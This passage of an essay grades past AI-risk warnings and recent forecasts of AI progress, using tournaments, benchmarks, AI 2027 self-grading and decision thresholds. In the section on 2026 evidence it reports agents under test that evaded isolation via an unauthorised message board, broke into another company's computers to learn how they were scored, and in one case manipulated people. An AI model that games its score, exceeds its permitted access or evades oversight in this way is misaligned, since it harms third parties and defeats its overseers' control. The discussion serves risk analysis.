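The warners have made bad forecasts about products too. AI Forecast Ledger lists a prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, now one of the best-known AI warners, that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. More recently, underestimating progress has been the more common error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than actually occurred.

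The table scores the main warners and critics on the same claims. It leaves out the first claim, that the technology is possible, because none of the seven denied it.

| | Date | Route | Harm | Acting early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950–1952 | About 25 years too early for a short test, probably too late for a long one | Right in outline | Loss of control, untested | Offered no plan |
| Wiener, 1960 | Gave none | Learning machines, right | Machines pursue a distorted purpose, confirmed on a small scale | Check the purpose first, still sound advice |
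| Good, 1959–1970 | Wrong several times | Right in outline | Human redundancy, untested | Said to hurry, later regretted it |
| Yudkowsky, 1999–2008 | Wrong | Wrong so far about small teams and little computing power | Extinction, untested | Disputed |
| Bostrom, 1998–2014 | Open until 2033 | Too broad to score | Extinction, untested | Disputed |
| Ng, 2015 | Open, but looks too late | Gave none | Too remote to worry about, open | Said it was pointless, wrong |
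| Etzioni, 2016 | Right for the first ten years, otherwise open | Gave none | Drew a conclusion his survey could not support | Not in question |

People disagree about whether acting early did more good than harm, because the warners also helped start the race they feared. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, to their first major backer, Peter Thiel. Sam Altman has said that Yudkowsky did more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, but Ngo credits him with getting people to start technical work on AI safety much earlier than they otherwise would have. Nobody knows which effect is larger, since someone else might have funded DeepMind or started the safety research.

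### The evidence of 2026

Until recently the fourth claim, about harm, rested almost entirely on argument. In July 2026, some AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

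The break-in fits Wiener's warning, because OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill and the agents pursued their score, which is close to skill but different. It also fits Bostrom's argument, because the agents gained access to other computers as a means to an end that had nothing to do with power. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) give the break-in a prominent place in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, their review of the year since Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book on the danger. By their account, agents had been getting loose inside OpenAI since May, and in a similar incident at Anthropic, agents manipulated people as well as computers.

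Such events are weaker evidence for the claim of extinction if we had other reasons to expect them. Suppose a break-in of this kind by 2026 had a 90% probability if Yudkowsky is right, and a 60% probability if AI is troublesome but people can keep it under control. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a reader who gave Yudkowsky's view a 10% probability should now give it about 14%. The break-in is much stronger evidence against Samuel's view that a machine can't do anything its programmers haven't put into it, because someone who held that view might have given the event a probability of 1%.

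The break-in is also evidence about how much warning people will get. In the basement scenario, people would have seen very little before the end. Here the agents belonged to a large company, they failed to avoid detection, and outsiders could study what they had done within weeks. This is closer to Christiano's gradual picture. It isn't entirely reassuring, though, because these agents weren't clever enough to wait, and Bostrom worried about systems that were.

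In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through pursuing goals that nobody intended. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The lack of a catastrophe so far is therefore weak evidence that the early warners were wrong about control. They predicted disaster from much more capable machines, and METR's main reason for accepting the claim will no longer hold if capabilities keep growing.

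None of this answers the book's critics, who object to its argument. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds the book more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with examples that don't quite make sense and premises it never fully explains. Mechanize, an AI company, has called the case for doom unfalsifiable in an essay that a LessWrong user reproduced with comments as *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*. A year of incidents can show that AI agents sometimes misbehave, but it can't supply a missing step in the argument between misbehaviour and everyone's death.

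Bensinger and colleagues break the case into steps, some of which people can check now, so the charge that nobody could ever refute it is too strong. The first step is that AI will not stop at the human level. In Go and several other fields it clearly hasn't, and there is no sign of a general ceiling. The second is that very capable systems will pursue goals. Agents in 2026 already pursue goals for long periods and work around obstacles, so this step is close to settled in practice, whether or not machines really want anything.

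The third step, that such systems will very likely pursue the wrong goals, is only partly settled. Developers have repeatedly trained systems that pursued goals the developers didn't want, but they have also trained many that follow instructions nearly all the time. Nobody knows which pattern will hold for systems that can outwit the people checking them. There is no direct evidence for or against the fourth step, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone. The fifth step is that governments could still prevent this by acting forcefully, which they have not tried.

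Yudkowsky has become more careful about dates since 1999. Bensinger and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, wrote in 2025 that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Almost nothing could prove the first statement wrong. If the second means something like 80% by 2045, it is a forecast that can be scored, and a much more cautious one than "no later than 2010". They were far less guarded about the harm, writing that if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

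## How recent forecasts of AI progress have scored

Forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do are much easier to grade than forecasts of extinction, because the systems' test scores on a given date are on record. Since 2021 several groups have made such forecasts with deadlines, many of which have passed.

### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks (standard tests) by 30 June of each of the next four years. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

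| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from mathematics contests) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. Someone told Steinhardt's group that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond any existing system, and Steinhardt thought the forecasters expected a lot of progress. The results on both MATH and MMLU were in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions.

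The size of the miss on MATH was partly a coincidence of timing. Researchers released the 50.3% result on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so with a deadline one day earlier, the same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic. When scores jump like this, how accurate a forecast for a single date looks can depend on whether that date falls just before or just after the jump.

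Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter, which may have made them look more confident than they were. But Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without that limit. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record. The score AI systems reached in 2022 was around the group's 75th percentile for 2026.

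A reader of Steinhardt's article suggested that the rise in scores on other benchmarks after their publication might have been a helpful reference class. Scores on Lambada, a language test, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader thought that even a score of 80% on MATH should have had more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was in hindsight.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 and published his reasons with them. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and that the MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. He also checked his reasons against what had happened. Most of the improvements he had listed happened, but he had forgotten that developers would train larger models on more data.

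He ranked himself and the public forecasting site Metaculus about equal, followed by the AI experts in a 2022 tournament, the superforecasters in the same tournament, and finally Hypermind. This ranking rests on only two benchmarks. The tournament also had no forecasts for 2023, so he judged its participants by how plausible their 2024 forecasts looked in light of Metaculus's forecasts a year later.

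### The 2022 tournament

For that tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill, give teams cash prizes for accuracy, and let them converge on good estimates. But after months of debate, the median AI expert still gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 0.4%.

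The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have since been settled. Four were about AI benchmarks or contests. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened, and the likelihood ratio in favour of the experts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
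| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. For the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts' probability was close to the 8% that Christiano gave in the bet he lost to Yudkowsky.

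All four results depended on how quickly language models improved, so someone who was wrong about that would be wrong four times. Multiplying the ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but that calculation is valid only if the results are independent. Together, they are probably only slightly stronger evidence than one result with a ratio of 3 or 4.

It also doesn't show that the experts were better forecasters in general, because superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields had nearly identical accuracy across all the settled questions. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts may expect rapid progress in whatever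 field they work in, which happened to be right for AI but not for carbon capture.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple methods: assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. The simple methods did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't occur. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

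### Forecasts made since 2025

The institute now runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry staff, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who answer new questions every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. Todd notes that OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them in September 2026.

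That forecast looks good so far as an answer to a yes-or-no question, because the experts thought such a solution more likely than not. But a 60% chance over fifteen years is only about 6% a year, if the chance is the same each year. Most of the experts evidently did not expect a solution within a year of being asked.

Other results from the panel follow the same pattern. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the hard part had only 15 problems, which makes the result less dramatic than it sounds. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, though not all the same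 one, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model before the survey closed.

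In 2022, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did, but the gap has since narrowed and on some questions reversed. In the same survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Both groups had raised their estimates of AI's eventual impact since the previous summer, superforecasters by more.

Another survey produced more accurate forecasts of benchmark scores. The AI Digest asked people to predict AI progress during 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses their answers. Most of the 421 respondents came through the AI Digest's monthly newsletter and social media. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

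| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

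Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within 77% of the ranges for FrontierMath and 87% for SWE-bench Verified, so these forecasters were fairly well calibrated about benchmarks. For revenue, it fell within only 58%, partly because the survey showed respondents an outdated revenue figure. But Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct figure, a typical forecaster would have expected about $19 billion at most.

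### Who was closest over eighteen months

In October 2026 Todd compared his own forecasts and those of superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and the public with what happened over the previous 18 months. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less, and Todd thinks his own forecasts were better than most. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. He suggests that what they predicted for six months' time would have been quite accurate if people had assumed it would take six to 18 months.

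Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had also expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best system had reached 94% by September.

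Todd gives two explanations for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny, but if progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, the same amount of progress later takes a system from 10% to 20%, not to 12%.

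Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic output or employment. But AI companies' revenue grew faster than many forecasters expected. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's median forecast, $225 billion for the leading AI companies together, may be too high.

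The ranking is useful but rough. The groups did not all answer the same questions, and some forecasts were formal while others were remarks in articles or interviews. A single period of unusually fast progress also favours whoever was most bullish, just as a market crash favours the analyst who always predicts one. Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. The ranking therefore supports his side of a dispute, although he does publish his own misses with their numbers.

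The company leaders did much worse in AI Forecast Ledger. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the "loudest" public predictions about AI and marked four as missed. Three of the four were company leaders' predictions for 2025. Sam Altman had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce, Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human.

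The ledger and Todd disagree partly because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd counts it as slightly too optimistic. Todd's standard doesn't excuse Musk, whose prediction has still not come true. But five predictions chosen because they attracted attention can't establish how accurate company leaders usually are, and Todd's wider comparison is better evidence of that.

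### AI 2027 and its authors' grades

The most detailed forecast of this period is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all of a leading company's programming in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The scenario includes many numerical predictions for the months before then, so that readers can check it as events unfold.

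Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario's predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario, where 1 means exactly on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario had OpenAI's valuation reaching $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. The company was actually worth $300 billion at publication and reached $500 billion in October, six months after publication, so on this measure the pace was about a third of the scenario's.

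Overall they put the pace of progress at about 65% of the scenario's. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion, but scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind. If the 65% pace continued, the 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027 would become about 32, and the scenario's events of 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In a later note Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to 75% as of July, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%.

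The forecasters graded their own scenario, so they had many chances to favor themselves. In February, they grouped the predictions into categories first, which gave a lower figure than averaging the individual predictions (75%) or taking their median (84%). But they judged progress in time horizons to be on pace by comparing it with what their model should have shown. Compared with the curve they had published, which contained an error, the pace was only 66%. They also decided for themselves that most of the scenario's qualitative descriptions had come true. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, recommend that independent institutions test influential forecasting models of this kind.

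A pace of 75% also isn't a probability score. Todd notes that the scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely, and that their median dates were later. Someone can consider 2027 the most likely year for an event and still think it will probably happen after 2027. To score the forecasters properly, we need their probabilities, which have changed a good deal. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated programmer was late 2029. In April he moved it to mid-2028, mainly because AI was getting better at programming faster than he had expected (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By August he had moved it to November 2027. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to January 2030 over the same months.

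In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds again because of an estimate from METR. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. *AI 2027* did not have a speed-up that large until five months later. The group's most aggressive model, less than three months old, had put the chance of such a speed-up at under 4%.

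The same authors found that reality was behind their scenario in August and ahead of it in November. The 65% and 75% figures describe how far AI had come since April 2025, averaged over benchmarks, revenue, computing power and other measures. The November figure describes how much AI was speeding up research at one company at one moment. Both findings can be true, because overall progress can lag the scenario while the research speedup at a given moment exceeds what the scenario assumed.

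The November figure is also much less certain. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If we attribute 80% of the acceleration to AI on a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8) if the rate doubled, but only about 1.2 if the rate rose to 1.3 times the historical one.

A surprising measurement can mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. Suppose someone trusted the model completely and gave a speed-up of 1.7 or more a 4% chance, and that METR was four times as likely to report such a figure if it was true as if it was false. METR's report would raise the odds from 4:96 to 16:96, so that person should now give the speed-up a 14% chance of being real. Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that their model was probably wrong. That is reasonable if they never had much confidence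 in it, but then the earlier forecasts they based on it deserve less confidence too.

They all now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will probably have AI systems during 2027 that it would choose over the best human researchers working without AI. They think this makes a pause urgent. Their forecast will soon be easy to check, and under the rule for moving dates, their earlier median dates stay on their record whatever happens.

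Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported finding no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

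Anthropic may be further along than Google DeepMind, or AI may write most of a company's code without making its research much faster. Either way, evidence from one company is a weak basis for a forecast about the whole industry. The case for an AI-driven speed-up was stronger in November than in August, but the size of the speed-up is still very uncertain.

### Do better forecasters see more danger?

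The people who expected fast progress have mostly been closer to the truth, but that may not be a reason to trust them about catastrophe as well. In the tournament, which asked about both, the most accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the least accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants by their accuracy on the settled questions and compared their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

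This is weaker evidence than it appears, because 38 questions are too few to measure skill well. Chance in the accuracy scores hides part of any real relationship:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that is due to skill)

If only a quarter of the variation in accuracy came from skill, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as 0.1. A correlation that small would be hard to notice with 169 people, because chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.08 in either direction. The results make a strong relationship unlikely but don't rule out a modest one.

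The settled questions also covered much more than AI. On the four about AI, the experts did better than the superforecasters and were also more worried about AI. But the two groups differ in many ways. People who think AI is dangerous may be more likely to become AI experts, and people who work on AI may expect it to improve quickly for the same reason that carbon-capture experts expected too much of carbon capture.

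In the AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014 on the benchmark questions, compared with +0.059 for those who expected them later. Higher scores are better, but chance could easily produce a difference this large, so the two groups did not clearly differ in accuracy over one year. The survey also included few optimists for comparison, as three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

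A forecast of AI catastrophe combines at least two estimates: how likely very powerful AI is to arrive, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe if it does. Suppose a superforecaster gives a 40% chance of powerful AI by 2100 and a 1% chance of extinction if it arrives, for a total of 0.4%. An expert gives 75% and 4%, for a total of 3%. These totals match the medians in the tournament, but the estimates behind them are invented. If AI progress then convinces the superforecaster that powerful AI is certain, her total rises to 1%, still only a third of the expert's, because she has learned nothing about how likely powerful AI is to cause extinction.

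She might have reason to raise that figure too. If powerful AI comes sooner than she expected, people will have less time to learn how to control it. Her mistake about capabilities may also have come from a habit of expecting the future to resemble the past, which would lower her estimate of catastrophe as well. But a forecaster who habitually expects dramatic change would have predicted recent benchmark results well and would overestimate the danger. We can't learn from benchmark scores which habit is the better guide to what happens after powerful AI arrives.

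A few scored questions bear more directly on harm. In Steinhardt's first contest, progress was slower than forecast on only one benchmark, which tested whether a system could resist deliberate attempts to fool it. People worried about safety would fear this combination of faster-than-expected gains in capability and slower-than-expected gains in robustness, but the robustness result comes from only one image-recognition test over one year.

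The AI Digest's survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the rating for models' ability to act autonomously would do the same, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high. Many respondents doubted that a model could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. All three increases happened, and the forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as from answering 50% each time. The questions were about OpenAI's judgment of what its models could help someone do, not about whether anyone would do it.

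The tournament's next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so if he has, the result will favour the experts' view of when AGI arrives by nine to one. Most of the two groups' disagreement about extinction could remain.

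## When a doubtful warning justifies action

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before anyone can settle that disagreement, and doing nothing is also a decision. They don't need to know that a warning is true to act on it. People buy fire insurance even though they don't expect their houses to burn down, because the premium is small compared with the loss.

### The threshold for acting

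Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the loss if it is real and nobody acts, r the share of that loss that acting would avert, and C the cost of acting. Someone who does nothing should expect to lose p × L on average. Someone who acts pays C and should still expect to lose p × (1 − r) × L. Acting is better when C + p(1 − r)L is less than pL, which simplifies to

p × r × L > C

The threshold probability is therefore C/(r × L). Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit, the disaster would cost 1,000, and the precaution would avert 10% of the loss (or, equivalently, would have a 10% chance of preventing the whole disaster). The threshold is then 1%, so a warning that is 98% likely to be false would still justify the precaution.

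Anyone who acts at such low probabilities will mostly respond to false alarms. Katja Grace points out on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, that if losing a flock is a hundred times as bad as running to protect it, it is worth answering up to ninety-nine false alarms to stop one wolf. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* describes villagers who call the boy an alarmist because no wolf appeared. If his 5% is right, no wolf will appear in ten straight alarms about 60% of the time.

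Under this rule, no danger is probable enough to justify a precaution that would not work, since r is then zero, or one that would make the danger worse, since r is then negative.

### One judgment from start to finish

The figures in this example are illustrative. A reader hears a warning about a new technology and finds a reference class of similar warnings. In that class, 1 warning in 50 proved true, so she starts with odds of 1 to 49. She thinks a person with this warner's record would be three times as likely to give the warning if the danger were real as if it were not, so by Bayes' rule she triples the odds. Experts who studied the question independently agree with the warner, and she thinks they would be twice as likely to agree if the danger were real as if it were not, so she then doubles the odds.

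Another reader accepts the same evidence but prefers a class in which only 1 warning in 1,000 proved true.

| | Starting from 1 in 50 | Starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class | 1 to 49 (2%) | 1 to 999 (0.1%) |
| Warner's record, × 3 | 3 to 49 (5.8%) | 3 to 999 (0.3%) |
| Independent experts agree, × 2 | 6 to 49 (10.9%) | 6 to 999 (0.6%) |
| Expected loss averted, at a cost of 1 | 10.9 | 0.6 |
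| Decision | Act | Don't act |

The two readers agree about the warner, the experts, the possible loss and the precaution. They reach opposite decisions only because they chose different reference classes. This evidence raises the probability to the 1% threshold only if the starting probability is at least about 0.17%.

A reader who can't choose between the classes will probably act. Even if she gives only 10% weight to the class with more true warnings, her estimate starts at 0.29% and rises to about 1.7%.

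The other factors need as much care as the reference class. For example, a track record should justify a factor of three only if it consists of predictions about harm, not about benchmark scores.

### Agreement that adds nothing

It is easy to overestimate how much expert agreement adds when the experts did not judge independently. Suppose three experts agree with the warner, and each would be twice as likely to agree if the danger were real as if it were not. If they judged independently, their agreement multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 2 × 2 × 2, or 8. But if two of them adopted the first one's view, they would have agreed with her whether or not the danger was real, so their agreement adds nothing and the correct factor is 2.

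This mistake could change the decision. The reader who started from 1 in 1,000 would reach 2.3% with a factor of 8 and act, although the evidence supports only 0.6%.

An expert's agreement with a warning is also weaker evidence when she may be deferring to the warner. Suppose an expert who thinks for herself would agree 80% of the time if the danger were real and 40% of the time if it were not. If there is a 70% chance that she copies the warner, those figures become 94% and 82%. Her agreement then multiplies the odds of danger by about 1.15 instead of 2.

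Garfinkel worries about newcomers who adopt Yudkowsky's estimate, and a thousand of them would add almost nothing to the case Yudkowsky made himself. Critics who all repeat one well-known sceptic add just as little to that sceptic's case. To judge how independent people's views are, a reader can ask whether they formed them before hearing the warner's, whether they have their own reasons, and whether disagreeing would have harmed them.

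### Spotting a neglected warning

Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, was among those most worried about al Qaeda before September 2001. He wanted a more direct way to recognise true warnings, so he and R. P. Eddy studied experts who had correctly predicted disasters but whom officials had ignored. One was the scientist who found that the levees in New Orleans could not withstand a major hurricane. In their book *Warnings* (2017), they call such people Cassandras, after the woman in Greek myth who could see the future but whom nobody believed.

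Their "Cassandra coefficient" has 24 factors, which an analyst weighs by judgment and not by formula, as Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, explains. Clarke described the four groups of factors to Big Think:

- The warner is a recognised expert who relies on data, has usually never predicted a disaster before, and feels personally responsible for making people listen.
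- The decision-makers have other priorities, don't understand the technical argument, or can each leave the problem to someone else. Harry Markopolos took his calculations about Bernie Madoff's fraud to American regulators six times, but the lawyers he spoke to could not follow them.
- The danger is very large or complicated, has never happened before, or sounds ridiculous. People giggled when Clarke and Eddy asked them about asteroids.
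- The critics dismiss the warning without finding anything wrong with the data.

According to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke also looks for people who give their data to other experts and ask them to prove it wrong.

These criteria have a serious weakness because Clarke and Eddy drew them mainly from warnings that came true. A criterion helps only if true warnings meet it more often than false ones, and studying only true warnings can't reveal how often false ones meet it. If 90% of the people who gave true warnings were experts with data, but 60% of those who gave false warnings were too, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5.

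Many of the criteria also explain why people ignored a warning, which is a separate question from whether it was true. A false warning about something unprecedented also sounds strange, and busy officials are just as likely to leave it to someone else.

A professional investor tried the criteria on the Madoff case in a review on the blog Bayesian Investor. The expert scored high, but the warning and the critics scored low, so the investor would have given the case fairly low priority, even though it was one of the book's examples. For other warnings, the criteria produced only a firm "maybe". The investor also noted that thousands of competent people warn that some company is in trouble, and the correct warnings look too much like the mistaken ones.

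The book discusses Yudkowsky's concerns about AI, but he only partly fits Clarke's description. He clearly feels responsible for making people listen. However, he had previously predicted extinction from nanotechnology, and he relies mostly on argument because there are no data on superintelligence.

The question about critics is the most useful of the four because a reader can check whether anyone has answered the warner's argument. But correct data are not enough. Drexler's arithmetic about replicators was also correct, but critics doubted that anyone could build them.

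### Should governments use probabilities of extinction?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any probability of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster could justify such a figure to a sceptic. She could use past cases, but nothing similar has happened. She could use a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk of a huge asteroid impact from thousands of small ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop. Or she could rely on her own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a guess.

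These guesses vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. The experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, which fall on opposite sides of the 1% threshold in the example above.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records can't be used to tell who is right about very small risks. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a figure below 1%. To tell her apart from a perfect forecaster, an evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score, or about a trillion with the Brier score. Someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million can therefore have an excellent record.

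Narayanan and Kapoor's last argument is about legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a reason, and a guess that reasonable people reject is not good enough. They want governments to act, but through policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible. They think restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely.

In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how the two can be confident that restrictions would increase it. This is a good objection, because whether a restriction helps depends on r, which is at least as hard to estimate as p.

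Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) unfairly accuses them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and object only to basing policy on the estimates we have for AI.

A more useful reply is to start from the decision. A researcher quoted in Marcus's newsletter says that we care about the probability of doom only as it relates to specific decisions, so the first step is to work out the threshold probability for each one. If a precaution is worthwhile above 0.01%, most of the forecasters in the tournament would support it and their disagreement hardly matters. If the threshold is 1%, whether to take the precaution depends on which forecasters are right. A government can refuse to name a probability, but taking the precaution still makes sense only if the probability is above the threshold,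 and declining it only if the probability is below.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own test is also stricter than it sounds. A rule that allowed only policies that help when the risk is negligible would exclude insurance, since fire insurance is a bad purchase if the risk of fire is negligible. They defend the strictness by putting the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That is reasonable for severe restrictions, but it assumes that an unnecessary restriction is worse than a missed danger.

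Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing when they compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to bet on God however unlikely he is. If L is a trillion, C is 1 and r is 10%, the threshold is one in 100 billion. Nobody can distinguish such a probability from zero, or tell whether a precaution would help or do harm. The rule is useful only for probabilities we have some way to estimate.

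### What false alarms cost

So far C has included only the direct cost of the precaution, but a false alarm can also make people ignore the next one. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, reports that one false alarm usually doesn't reduce people's response if they understand why it happened. Repeated false alarms do more damage.

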